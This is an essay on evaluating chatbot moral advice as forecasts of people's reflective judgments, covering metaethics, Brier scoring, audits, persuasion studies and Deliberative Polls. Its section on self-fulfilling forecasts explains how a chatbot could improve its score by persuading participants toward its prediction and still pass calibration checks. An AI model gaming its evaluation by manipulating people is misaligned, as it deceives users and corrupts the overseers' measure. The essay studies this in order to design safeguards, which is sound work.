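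The answer also proves less than it seems to, because it would work for any commitment. An enforcer who wants to do whatever his boss would approve of can use forecasts of his boss's approval the same way. He can use them to please his boss, but they don't show that he should want to. So premise 2 holds in a conditional form. If someone is committed to acting on her considered judgments, advice can be better or worse relative to those judgments.

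### Why considered attitudes should count

Premise 3 gives people's considered attitudes more authority than their present ones. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch argued that anyone who thinks attitudes determine value has trouble justifying this preference. Sobel summarizes and answers Enoch's argument in "Subjectivism and Idealization" (2009).

Enoch compares idealizing a person with repairing a watch. Repairing a watch makes sense because the actual time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch would always be right and repairing it would be pointless. A realist can justify informing Owen in the same way, since it makes his judgment more likely to be true, but an anti-realist who thinks that Owen's judgment settles the matter can't.

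Enoch also thinks that getting more plausible results is not enough to justify using considered attitudes instead of present ones, because a theory needs something to recommend it besides the results we were hoping for. David Lewis pointed out that we trust people's judgments more when they are well informed. Enoch explains this by saying that most of us are realists about value without noticing it, perhaps mistakenly. He concludes that anti-realists have a natural reason to rely on people's actual attitudes, but that doing so gives hopeless results, and that they lose this reason when they idealize the attitudes to get better results.

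Sobel replies that information gives people an accurate picture of what they are choosing. He describes a woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. In a sense she wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would get. Borrowing a phrase from Henry Sidgwick, Sobel says the point of idealizing is to give her a "perfect forecast" of what each option would be like. What a marriage would be like is an ordinary nonmoral fact, and an anti-realist can care about getting it right. Sobel compares this with a careful ice-cream tasting, where the organizers can clean the tasters' palates and vary the order of the flavors without any view about which flavor people should like best.

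This is a natural way to defend much of Owen's procedure. If he says no because he is picturing the grim ward where his grandmother died, he is rejecting something nobody has offered, and visiting two homes will correct the picture. The defense also covers his mother's side of the question, since what a home would be like for her is a fact too. It gives less support to the hour he spends hearing the best case against his answer, because whether a promise still binds when the person who received it has forgotten it is not a fact about what either future would be like. Sobel limits his argument to well-being, although he believes it also extends to reasons for action.

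Sobel also doubts that philosophers idealize in order to get the answers they want, since hardly anyone knows what a fully informed person would want. This defense is weaker for a two-week procedure, because a procedure is easier to rig when its results are easier to forecast. Someone who has watched 20 families go through it may be able to predict fairly well what the next one will decide, and could choose the visits to get the decision they want.

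Enoch answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but he had already conceded in 2005 that his objection doesn't apply to revisionary accounts, which propose replacing our ordinary ideas about value. The forecasting target can be presented as a revisionary account. Its advocates can argue on practical grounds that we should assess advice by people's considered attitudes, without claiming that those attitudes make advice right.

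### Coherent but cruel people

Informed reflection doesn't necessarily make people kinder. Gibbard imagined a Caligula with perfectly coherent attitudes who wants above all to make others suffer. Learning exactly what his victims feel would only help him make them suffer more.

Sharon Street accepted in 2009 that if reasons depend entirely on a person's own attitudes, a Caligula who endorsed torture on reflection would have reason to torture people. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* quotes her earlier argument that when two communities use "good" differently, there is "no standard independent of all of our and their evaluative attitudes" to decide between them. The rest of us can still condemn Caligula and lock him up, but a chatbot that advised him to torture people would have correctly forecast his considered judgment.

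Few people would still endorse cruelty like Caligula's after reflection, but milder cases aren't rare. A landlord might meet his dying tenant, hear every argument, and still endorse evicting him to get a higher rent.

Christine Korsgaard would reply that these people are less coherent than they look, because being an agent commits them to the categorical imperative. If she is right, enough reflection might correct them, though perhaps not within two weeks. Evaluators could instead disqualify cruel answers. An anti-realist can do this consistently, since condemning cruelty doesn't require moral facts, but the evaluators would be judging advice by their own values as well as by its accuracy. A chatbot could also refuse to recommend the eviction even if it predicts that the landlord will stand by it. That seems the best response, but it means giving up the idea that good advice is just an accurate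 forecast.

### Whose reflection counts

Evaluators could avoid depending on the landlord's conscience by asking a sample of the public to reflect on his case, but this changes what a forecast means. A 60% chance that Owen will say yes expresses uncertainty about one person, which ends when he answers, while a forecast that 60% of the public would say yes describes a disagreement that may persist however much anyone learns.

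Even in Owen's case, the forecast alone doesn't determine the advice. Let *p* be the probability that he would endorse moving his mother. Let *a* be the loss from moving her if he would have endorsed keeping her at home, and *b* the loss from keeping her at home if he would have endorsed moving her. The expected loss is (1 − *p*)*a* from moving her and *pb* from keeping her at home, so moving her is better only if *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is twice *b*, the threshold is two-thirds, and a 60% forecast favors keeping her at home. Owen can at least say how bad he thinks each mistake would be.

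A divided public is harder to advise. Suppose a city council asks whether its care homes may lock bedroom doors at night. The chatbot predicts that after reflection 60% of residents would say yes and 40% no, and this turns out to be exactly right. What the council should do depends on a further rule:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| The majority decides | Allow locked doors |
| Any change needs two-thirds support | Keep the doors unlocked |
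| Nobody may be locked in without having agreed | Lock only the doors of those who agreed |
| Each home decides for itself | Some homes lock doors and others don't |

The forecast is compatible with all of these rules, and choosing between them is a moral question. The council could ask the same residents to reflect on which rule to use, but the residents may disagree about that too. The forecast still helps the council, which can now expect two-fifths of informed residents to oppose locked doors.

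Even a large sample does not include everyone who matters. The decision about Owen's mother affects her most, but her dementia may prevent her from completing any reflection procedure.

### Deferring to a forecaster

Even if Owen's judgment is the one that counts and the chatbot predicts it well, simply taking the chatbot's word seems odd. Sarah McGrath turned this kind of unease into a challenge for moral realists in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011).

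*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* illustrates her puzzle with two cases. Luc believes that Tartu is in Estonia because a geography expert told him so, and nobody objects. John believes that eating meat is permissible, but his only reason is that Stephanie, whom he regards as a moral expert, told him so, and this seems suspicious. If moral realism is true, there should be moral experts, and deferring to them should be no odder than deferring to geographers. Since it does seem odder, we have some reason to doubt moral realism.

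The puzzle concerns pure deference, where the expert has no advantage in nonmoral knowledge or clarity of mind. It doesn't arise when a teacher who is angry with a disruptive student lets a calmer colleague suggest the grade.

McGrath observed that emotivists and relativists can easily explain the unease, since they don't believe in deep moral facts for an expert to report. This seems to support premise 1. But the puzzle also arises for any anti-realist who, like Korsgaard, thinks the answer to a moral question doesn't depend on whom you ask, as noted in the paper on epistemic peers.

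A version of this problem also arises for the forecasting target. What Owen would judge after a given procedure is an empirical question, and the chatbot may predict the answer better than he can. Deferring to it should then be as unobjectionable as deferring about Tartu. Yet his sister would probably be appalled if Owen told her that he had moved their mother because of a chatbot's 85% forecast.

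Some of Owen's deference to the chatbot is unobjectionable. He has barely slept and knows little about care homes, so he resembles the angry teacher. But the chatbot also predicts how he would weigh his promise against his mother's safety, and his tiredness and ignorance don't fully justify leaving that to a machine.

Hills would say that Owen lacks moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is right can follow an explanation of why it is right, give one in her own words, and infer the conclusion from the reasons and the reasons from the conclusion, both in this case and in similar ones. The 85% figure alone gives Owen none of these abilities. He couldn't explain the move to his sister, or work out whether he may now sell his mother's furniture. Hills also thinks that right actions have moral worth only when people do them for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct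 change only because someone told him to acts rightly, but his action has no moral worth. Her account assumes that there are moral truths to understand, so an anti-realist would have to restate it, perhaps in terms of reasons that Owen would stand by.

Robert Howell's explanation, which Hills also discusses, is that a judgment taken on trust may not fit with a person's feelings and other beliefs. This is a particular danger with forecasts. If Owen acts on the prediction and skips the two weeks, he may never come to hold the judgment the chatbot predicted.

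None of this shows that deference is always wrong. Hills cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognizing it, and should have trusted the women who pointed it out. Hills agrees that some people do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) adds that relying on moral testimony may be less than ideal without being bad.

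A better adviser would tell Owen which considerations are likely to change his mind, and why. *How moral philosophers can help society* (Mintz-Woo, 2025) describes "weak" moral experts who fit this role. They know several moral positions that might be correct and can work out what follows from each. A weak expert could show Owen that his view of promises would also forbid the ambulance call, without knowing whether he will change his view. Another adviser might predict that he will change his view but be unable to say why. *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* (Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce) argues more generally against reducing moral expertise to a single model. Forecasting may be one part of moral expertise, but the four premises don't show that it is the whole.

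### How realists could use the forecasts

Realists can value the same forecasts as indirect evidence of what is right. If people make fewer moral mistakes when they are informed and calm, a forecast of their judgments in that state is evidence of the moral facts, as a watch is evidence of the time in Enoch's comparison.

The evidence gets weaker at each step. Suppose people's considered yes-or-no judgments were right 70% of the time, and the chatbot predicted those judgments correctly 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error were independent, the chatbot's forecasts would match the moral truth 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). Researchers can measure the 90% figure, but to measure the 70% figure they would need another way to find out what is right.

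Someone who is unsure about realism may also have reason to defer to reflection. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* calls this strategy robust. If there are stance-independent moral facts, our idealized values can hopefully track them, and if they can't, "we never had a chance in the first place". If there are no such facts, our idealized values still matter to us. The argument for the first case is incomplete, because reflection could lead people away from a truth they had already grasped. The essay itself warns of arguments that persuade by exploiting quirks of the human mind.

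The case for deferring also depends on how settled a person's views are. The essay compares morality with athletic fitness, which can mean a marathon runner's fitness or a sprinter's. Someone who hasn't chosen between them loses little by exploring further. A committed marathon runner who knows that sprinters are fit in a different way has no obligation to reopen the question, and would lose something by doing so. Owen is torn, so he has good reason to want the chatbot's forecast whether or not realism is true. His sister has made up her mind about promises, so she has reason to defer to reflection only to the extent that she suspects she has missed something.

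## Scoring a forecast without letting the forecaster shape the result

Owen's answer alone can't show whether the chatbot forecasts well, so testers need to compare many forecasts with the judgments people reach. They also need to make sure the chatbot didn't talk people into the judgments it had predicted.

### Running the test

A full test has four steps:

1. The testers fix the question, the reflection procedure, the people who will go through it and the scoring rule.
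2. The chatbot receives all of this, including any briefing, and states its probabilities. The testers seal them, for example by lodging the file with a notary.
3. The participants go through the procedure without seeing the forecast and give their answers.
4. The testers open the file and calculate the score.

The order prevents some easy ways of cheating. Otherwise, testers could see the forecast and then choose a briefing that pushes people towards it, or see the answers and then choose a scoring rule that favours the chatbot.

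Suppose 500 residents of Owen's city are asked, "May someone break a promise to keep a parent at home once the parent has dementia and needs care at night?" At first, 40% say yes. After a weekend of reading a briefing and discussing it, 58% say yes. The chatbot, which had the 40% figure, had forecast a 0.55 chance that each person would say yes afterward.

### The Brier score

Forecasting tournaments commonly use a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For one yes-or-no answer, the Brier score is

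*B = (p − y)²*

where *p* is the forecast probability of a yes, and *y* is 1 if the person says yes and 0 if they say no. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the person says yes and 0.64 if they say no. Someone who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25 every time.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating their true belief. To see why, suppose the forecaster believes that the chance of a yes is *q* but states *p*. The score they should expect is

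*q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)*

The forecaster can't change the second term, *q(1 − q)*, by stating a different number. The first term is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so any misstatement makes the expected score worse.

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If testers scored the plain distance between *p* and *y*, a forecaster who believed 0.58 would expect a distance of 0.487 for reporting 0.58 and 0.42 for claiming certainty, so the rule would reward exaggeration. The Brier score can also stop rewarding honesty if the developer's reward depends on something other than the average score. If the city buys only the best-scoring of ten chatbots, a developer may do better with overconfident forecasts, which score worse on average but come first more often.

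In the example, 58% of participants say yes, so *q* is 0.58 for a participant chosen at random:

| Forecast for every participant | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.40 (no change) | (0.40 − 0.58)² + 0.2436 = 0.2760 |
| 0.55 (the chatbot) | (0.55 − 0.58)² + 0.2436 = 0.2445 |
| 0.58 (best possible constant forecast) | 0 + 0.2436 = 0.2436 |

### Skill

A score of 0.2445 looks poor, since always saying 0.5 gets 0.25. To see how much the chatbot knew about the effects of reflection, testers can compare it with the forecast that nobody changes their mind:

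*Skill = 1 − B / B₀*

Here *B* is the chatbot's score and *B₀* is the score of the no-change forecast. The chatbot's skill is 1 − 0.2445/0.2760, or 11.4%. The best forecast that gives everyone the same number would have reached 11.7%, so the chatbot achieved almost all the improvement available to such a forecast.

Suppose the testers also ask whether care workers may slap residents who refuse their medicine, and 3% say yes both before and after the weekend. A chatbot that repeats the earlier poll gets a Brier score of 0.0291, about eight times better than 0.2445, without any skill. Its developer could improve its average score just by adding easy questions. Raw accuracy is therefore a poor measure of skill unless testers account for how hard the questions were. According to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023), forecasting researchers usually adjust scores for difficulty, and they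 define skill as consistently strong performance relative to others across many questions.

Skill matters especially for the forecasting target because the no-change forecast describes what people already think. A chatbot with zero skill may report current opinion accurately, but Owen could learn what his neighbors think without it. When hardly anyone changes their mind, *B₀* is already close to the best possible score, and skill on a single question means little. Testers should therefore add up the scores over all questions before dividing.

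If the chatbot knows each person's first answer, it should have to beat a harder baseline. Suppose that of every 100 participants, 36 say yes both times, 38 say no both times, 22 switch to yes and 4 switch to no. Forecasting with certainty that everyone repeats their first answer scores 0.26. A forecaster who knew how often each side switches would give a 0.90 probability of a final yes to those who began with yes and 0.37 to those who began with no, and would score about 0.175, much better than any constant forecast.

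### The noise ceiling

No forecaster could expect a perfect score, because people don't always repeat their own answers. Suppose one participant, Ruth, would say yes seven times out of ten if she relived the weekend with no memory of it. Even a forecaster who knew everything about her couldn't do better than to forecast a 0.7 chance of yes, which has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

The noise ceiling is the best accuracy that any forecaster can reach given this inconsistency. Since low Brier scores are good, it appears there as a lowest possible score. If *πᵢ* is the chance that person *i* says yes, then

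*lowest expected Brier score = average of πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)*

Testers can't observe *πᵢ* directly, but they can estimate the lowest expected score by asking people the same question twice. If the two answers are independent, person *i* gives different answers with probability 2*πᵢ*(1 − *πᵢ*), so the lowest expected score is half the proportion of people who give different answers. If 20% do, no forecaster can expect to score below 0.10.

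The same 20% also limits how often a forecaster can name the right answer, but less precisely. If everyone is equally inconsistent, the limit is about 89%. If 60% of people never waver and the other 40% effectively toss a coin, the limit is 80%. A chatbot that gets 80% of answers right might therefore have reached the limit or still have room to improve.

With a noise level of 0.10, the chatbot's score of 0.2445 divides into three parts:

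- 0.1000 comes from people's inconsistency, which no forecaster can remove.
- 0.1436 comes from giving everyone the same forecast although they differ.
- 0.0009 comes from forecasting 55% when the share was 58%.

A city council that needs only the overall share can ignore every figure except 0.0009. Owen has more reason to care about 0.1436, because he wants to know what he himself would conclude, and a forecast that fits the average resident may not fit him.

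Asking twice doesn't measure the noise perfectly. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which makes the noise look smaller than it is. Others may learn something in between and change their minds, which makes it look larger.

### What a sample of 500 can hide

Testers usually want to know what the whole city would conclude, but a sample gives only an estimate. If the true share is *s* and the sample has *n* people, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For 500 people and a share of 50%, this is about 2.2 percentage points, so the sample's result will fall within about 4.4 points of the true share 95% of the time.

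On a single question, sampling error is enough to hide which of two good forecasts is better. Suppose 58% of the whole city would say yes, and one chatbot forecasts 60% while another forecasts 55%. The 60% forecast is closer to the truth, but it will be closer to the sample's result only about 59% of the time. The test could still easily show that a no-change forecast of 40% is worse than either.

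Over many questions, testers who know the sample size can correct for much of this error by subtracting what sampling adds to the average squared error, about 5 squared percentage points. Without this correction, even a perfect forecaster would seem to miss by about 2.2 points, and a chatbot with a typical error of 3 points would seem to miss by about 3.7 (√(9 + 5) ≈ 3.7).

If the same 500 people answer every question, 50 questions about care homes don't provide 50 independent tests. A sample with too many family carers will be off in a similar way on all of them. Discussion also makes the answers less independent, because people in the same group influence each other. With groups of 12 and a correlation of only 0.05 between members' answers, the standard error rises from 2.2 to about 2.8 points. The formula also doesn't account for the residents who refused to give up a weekend, who may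 differ from those who came.

### Auditing a few questions out of many

A procedure such as a Deliberative Poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after briefing and discussion, is too much work to repeat for every question people ask a chatbot. Random audits reduce the work. The chatbot answers 1,000 questions, the testers seal the answers, and a lottery then picks 20 of the questions to put to real participants.

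Honest forecasting remains optimal even though nobody will ever check 980 of the answers. Each question has a 2% chance of selection, so the expected total score is

*E(total) = (20/1000) × (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₁₀₀₀)*

where *Sⱼ* is the score that the chatbot should expect on question *j* if the lottery picks it. Multiplying everything by 0.02 doesn't change which forecast minimizes each *Sⱼ*, and that is still the true belief. The argument requires that nobody can predict the draw and that every question could come up. If the testers quietly skip the difficult ones, the score gives no reason for honesty on those. They can instead give expensive questions a smaller chance of selection, provided they give them correspondingly more weight when they do come up.

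An audit of 20 questions is still weak evidence of how good the chatbot is. *The forecasting proficiency test*, a newsletter article by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, estimates that it takes about 100 different questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Five audits of 20 questions would provide that many, as long as the developer didn't replace the chatbot between audits.

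Audits also can't test forecasts about reflection that would take too long to carry out. Testers can find out what people conclude after a weekend or even a year, but not what Owen would conclude after 200 years of thought or at the ideal limit, so audits can't select those questions. Good forecasts for a weekend, a month and a year would make a ten-year forecast more credible, but nobody would have checked it.

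### Scoring without an outcome

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to reward good forecasts when no outcome will ever be available. Forecasters are divided into separate groups, and each is rewarded for coming close to the median forecast of another group. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and seek the truth, the best way to predict its median is to do the same.

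But the forecasters could also agree on an answer that takes no effort. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating deaths from pandemics over the next century. They earn a prize only if their answers match, so all three could say zero without research, and none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. Saying zero stops working if Bob and Charlie know that one of the group always researches carefully and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer.

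In the first study, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes, and another for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, people who had excelled in earlier tournaments. On the main measure, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat a group with no reward for accuracy. On a second measure, which used the full range of each forecast, the group scored against the panel did slightly worse. However, the panel competed on real outcomes, which would be impossible for a question about what people would endorse after 200 years of reflection.

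The second study had no such link to real outcomes. Two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths, with prizes for predicting the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. But their combined median forecast for total deaths that year was 280,000. The actual number, just under 379,000, was within the range they considered possible, but the gap shows that two teams can agree and both be far from the truth. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

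A self-resolving prediction market, which Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose, has forecasters take turns instead. Each one sees the earlier forecasts and states a new one, and after each turn the market may end at random. The last forecast then replaces the outcome. Everyone except the last few forecasters receives a payment for moving the previous forecast closer to it:

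*payment = r ln(p/p′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′))*

Here *p* is the forecaster's probability of a yes, *p′* is the probability just before it, and *r* is the market's final probability. If a forecaster moves the probability from 0.40 to 0.55 and the market ends at 0.60, they earn about 0.076. If it ends at 0.40, they lose about 0.045. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, so nobody's payment depends on the forecast of someone they could easily mislead.

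Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster expects to gain by lying if the others are honest. This holds because later forecasters bring enough new information to make the last forecast a reasonable substitute for the truth. The market also has equilibria in which everyone repeats the same number, but forecasters earn nothing in them.

The proof assumes that forecasters are fully rational, share the same prior beliefs, and each have information that is independent of the others' once the true answer is fixed. Chatbots that have learned from much the same text are unlikely to meet the last condition. If they all overestimate how many people would become vegetarians after long reflection, each chatbot's forecast will confirm the previous one's mistake. Reciprocal scoring has the same weakness, because a forecaster who noticed the mistake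 would expect to lose money by correcting it, unless she thought the others would notice it too.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) warns that an ordinary market that pays out on its own final price is a bubble, since nothing outside the market gives the price a value. Srinivasan and colleagues designed their payment rule to avoid this problem, but they consider empirical tests the most important next step. For now, both methods are better suited to combining informed guesses about very long reflection than to showing that the guesses are accurate.

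### Forecasts that make themselves true

All the scores so far assume that the forecast doesn't affect what people conclude. An adviser could break this assumption by telling participants what it expects them to think, or by arguing for that view. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recounts how Perdomo and colleagues formalized this problem in 2020 as performative prediction, in which predictions change the outcomes they are about because people act on them. It also gives an example from finance, where a formula for pricing options became more accurate because traders used it to set prices.

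Perdomo and colleagues called a prediction performatively stable if it is accurate about the outcomes that follow once people have acted on it. Let *q(p)* be the share of participants who say yes after the chatbot has announced *p* and advised them accordingly. The announcement is stable if *p = q(p)*. The expected Brier score becomes

*(p − q(p))² + q(p)(1 − q(p))*

The proof that honesty is optimal treated the second term as fixed, but the chatbot can now change it. The term is smallest when nearly everyone agrees, so the chatbot can improve its score by persuading people towards unanimity. If 58% would have said yes without the chatbot, the best constant forecast scores 0.2436, where lower is better. If the chatbot persuades people until 85% say yes, and forecasts 85%, its score improves to 0.1275.

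If developers keep training a chatbot on its forecasting score, or select whichever version scores best, they will tend to favor versions whose advice moves people towards the forecast, even if they don't intend to.

A chatbot can shape the outcomes it forecasts and still pass a check that events it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can pass demanding tests of this kind while producing the worst possible expected loss once people have reacted to it. For example, a chatbot could confuse people so thoroughly that each of them is equally likely to choose either of two answers, and then correctly forecast 50%.

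### How strongly chatbots influence people

The threat grows with how far a chatbot can shift people's views in the time a reflection procedure takes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a person who argued for it. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

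The AI systems moved people about 13 points further than the neutral chat did. The human persuaders moved them less:

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

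The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI system increased the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

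The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. The limited version did no better than the coached debaters, but it still moved people by nearly ten points. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

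Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed the systems to persuade, so an ordinary advice chatbot may have less influence. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A tester who records answers at the end of the weekend would therefore mistake a mostly temporary effect for a considered judgment. Asking again much later would reveal some of this error, but a month may be too soon. Earlier research on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues found that the effect of a chatbot conversation hadn't measurably faded after two months.

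*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested how moral advice affects people's answers to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to your uncle for $200 after finding that you could get $300 online. In the first study, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read altruistic advice. Telling people that the advice came from a philosopher made no detectable difference to their answers, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable.

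In the second study, 490 people tried out the chatbot first, and half of them got deliberately useless advice, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to someone whose colleagues weren't doing their share. This half rated the chatbot much less trustworthy than the others did, but its later advice about a dilemma influenced both groups about equally. Answers changed by an average of 18.5 points, but this figure counts changes in both directions, and no group answered twice without advice, so some of the change is probably the ordinary inconsistency that sets the noise ceiling.

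In the third study, 663 people saw a selfish recommendation with good reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient and resent being sold cheaply. The recommendation alone moved people about 7 points toward the advice, and adding good reasons made it no more persuasive. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points away from it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if it does.

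Even if the chatbot never argues, saying "I recommend moving her" may shift Owen's answer towards its forecast without giving him anything new to think about. His answer on the second Sunday would then partly reflect his trust in the chatbot, but it would be scored as evidence that the trust was justified.

### Keeping the forecaster away from the participants

The simplest safeguard is to use participants who don't talk to the chatbot or see its forecast during the procedure. The chatbot then can't persuade them, so the Brier score is proper again. Owen, though, asked for advice because he wanted it before he decided. Testers could ask some volunteers to wait for their advice until they had finished reflecting, and score the chatbot only on its forecasts for them. But people who agree to wait may be less desperate than Owen, so the chatbot's accuracy for them might not match its accuracy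 for him.

The chatbot can still influence participants indirectly if it helps write their briefings, so the testers should appoint independent writers and forbid them to use the chatbot under test. The testers should also have someone check the facts before the weekend, since Hackenburg's participants could rarely pick out the false claims themselves. The chatbot should see the briefing only once it is finished, before making its forecast. An independent briefing can still be one-sided, in which case the chatbot may accurately forecast the result of a poor procedure.

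These measures protect the score, but they don't show how the chatbot affects the people who use it. To measure that effect, testers can randomly assign participants to reflect with or without the chatbot. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats a published prediction as an intervention with a causal effect on the outcome, and random assignment is the standard way to measure such effects. The paper assumes that the predictor influences people only through the number it announces. A chatbot can also influence people in many other ways during a conversation, so testers have to randomize access to the whole chatbot and not just to its forecast.

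Suppose the sealed forecast is that 70% will say yes. In the group without the chatbot, 58% do, compared with 69% in the group with it. The forecast was 12 points too high for the first group but only one point too high for the second, probably because the chatbot influenced people's answers. The testers should therefore score the forecast on the group without the chatbot and compare the two groups to measure the chatbot's influence. They should also assign whole discussion groups rather than individuals to each condition, since one person who has used the chatbot could pass on its arguments to the rest of their discussion group.

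This takes many more people. With 250 participants in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so even the 11-point difference in the example would only just be distinguishable from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, testers would need nearly 1,600 people in each group, and more if discussion makes their answers more alike.

A difference between the groups also doesn't show that the chatbot manipulated anyone, because it may have told people something true and important that the briefing left out. Testers could check this by giving a third group the same facts in writing, without the chatbot's recommendation. If that group also reached 69%, the information would explain the change. If it stayed at 58%, the recommendation or the conversation itself would be the more likely cause.

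Random assignment can remove the chatbot's influence only during the test. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. Participants in the group without the chatbot may therefore arrive with opinions it helped them form. Testers can ask participants how much they have used it, but can't randomly assign that past use.

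## Deliberative Polls as the standard of comparison

An audit of a chatbot's forecasts needs a reflection procedure that different organizers can repeat with different people. The Deliberative Poll is probably the closest to an established one. The political scientist James Fishkin originated the method in 1988, and organizers have since held more than 150 Deliberative Polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*.

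In *Why deliberative polling?*, published in Korea JoongAng Daily, Fishkin describes two faults of ordinary opinion polls that he wanted to correct. The first is that most people know little about most policies, which is sensible because one vote among millions won't change anything, however well informed the voter is. The second is that people answer questions they have never thought about. Many Americans, for example, gave pollsters their opinions on the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. A chatbot could learn to predict such answers, but they aren't anyone's considered judgment. A Deliberative Poll is supposed to answer a different question: "What would the people think, under good conditions for thinking about the issue?"

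### How a Deliberative Poll works

The standard procedure has six steps:

1. The organizers draw a random sample of the population and survey it before telling anyone anything about the issue.
2. They invite members of the sample to a weekend of discussion, and check that those who accept resemble the rest in their opinions as well as in age and sex.
3. Participants receive a briefing that sets out the pros and cons of each option. An advisory group vets it for balance and accuracy.
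4. At the weekend, participants talk in randomly assigned groups of 12 to 15. A trained moderator keeps the discussion civil but contributes no information. Each group agrees on questions for the experts.
5. All the groups then meet to put their questions to experts who disagree with each other. The experts give no speeches. Group discussions and expert sessions alternate.
6. Participants answer the original questions again.

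Fishkin and Luskin describe a European poll with an additional questionnaire on arrival. If it repeats the opening questions, organizers can tell which conclusions people reached from reading at home and which they reached at the event.

Fishkin calls a control group "desirable". Its members come from the same population and answer the same questions at about the same times, but they get no briefing and attend no discussion. Suppose support for locking care-home doors at night rises from 40% to 58% among participants. In the same month a resident wanders onto a motorway and dies, and support in the control group rises from 40% to 47%. The estimated effect of the poll is then

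*(58 − 40) − (47 − 40) = 11 points*

Without the control group, the organizers would have credited the weekend with all 18 points.

The Stanford lab says that the changes in opinion "represent the conclusions the public would reach" if people had more opportunity to learn about the issues. In the notation used for Owen, the participants' average *J(i, q, R)* is supposed to estimate the average for everyone, including the millions who will never go through *R*. For that to work, the participants must resemble the public and respond to the arguments as the rest of the public would. *R* must also count as "good conditions". Fishkin's method requires "balance", the sort of evaluative word Crispin Wright warned about. In practice, the organizers substitute something observable, the approval of an advisory group.

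### Texas, America in One Room and Shin-Kori

Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity companies used Deliberative Polls to consult their customers about future supplies. Each sample had roughly 200 people, and the options included fossil-fuel plants, renewable energy and programs to reduce demand. Fishkin reports that the share of customers willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, averaged over the eight polls. He credits the polls with helping to bring wind power to Texas.

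In America in One Room, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a weekend in September 2019 discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group answered the same questions without attending. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reanalysed data from this poll and three later American ones as a standard for judging how chatbots influence people. Across the questions, the average Democrat and the average Republican moved 0.31 points closer on a scale from 0 to 10. Chance would not easily explain that change, but it is small after a weekend of discussion.

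In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin and colleagues report that a year after the 2019 weekend, participants differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they actually voted. The researchers attribute this to greater political engagement. The weekend therefore had lasting effects, but a vote for president combines many judgments. For scoring a forecast, it would be more useful to know whether participants still gave the same answers about immigration.

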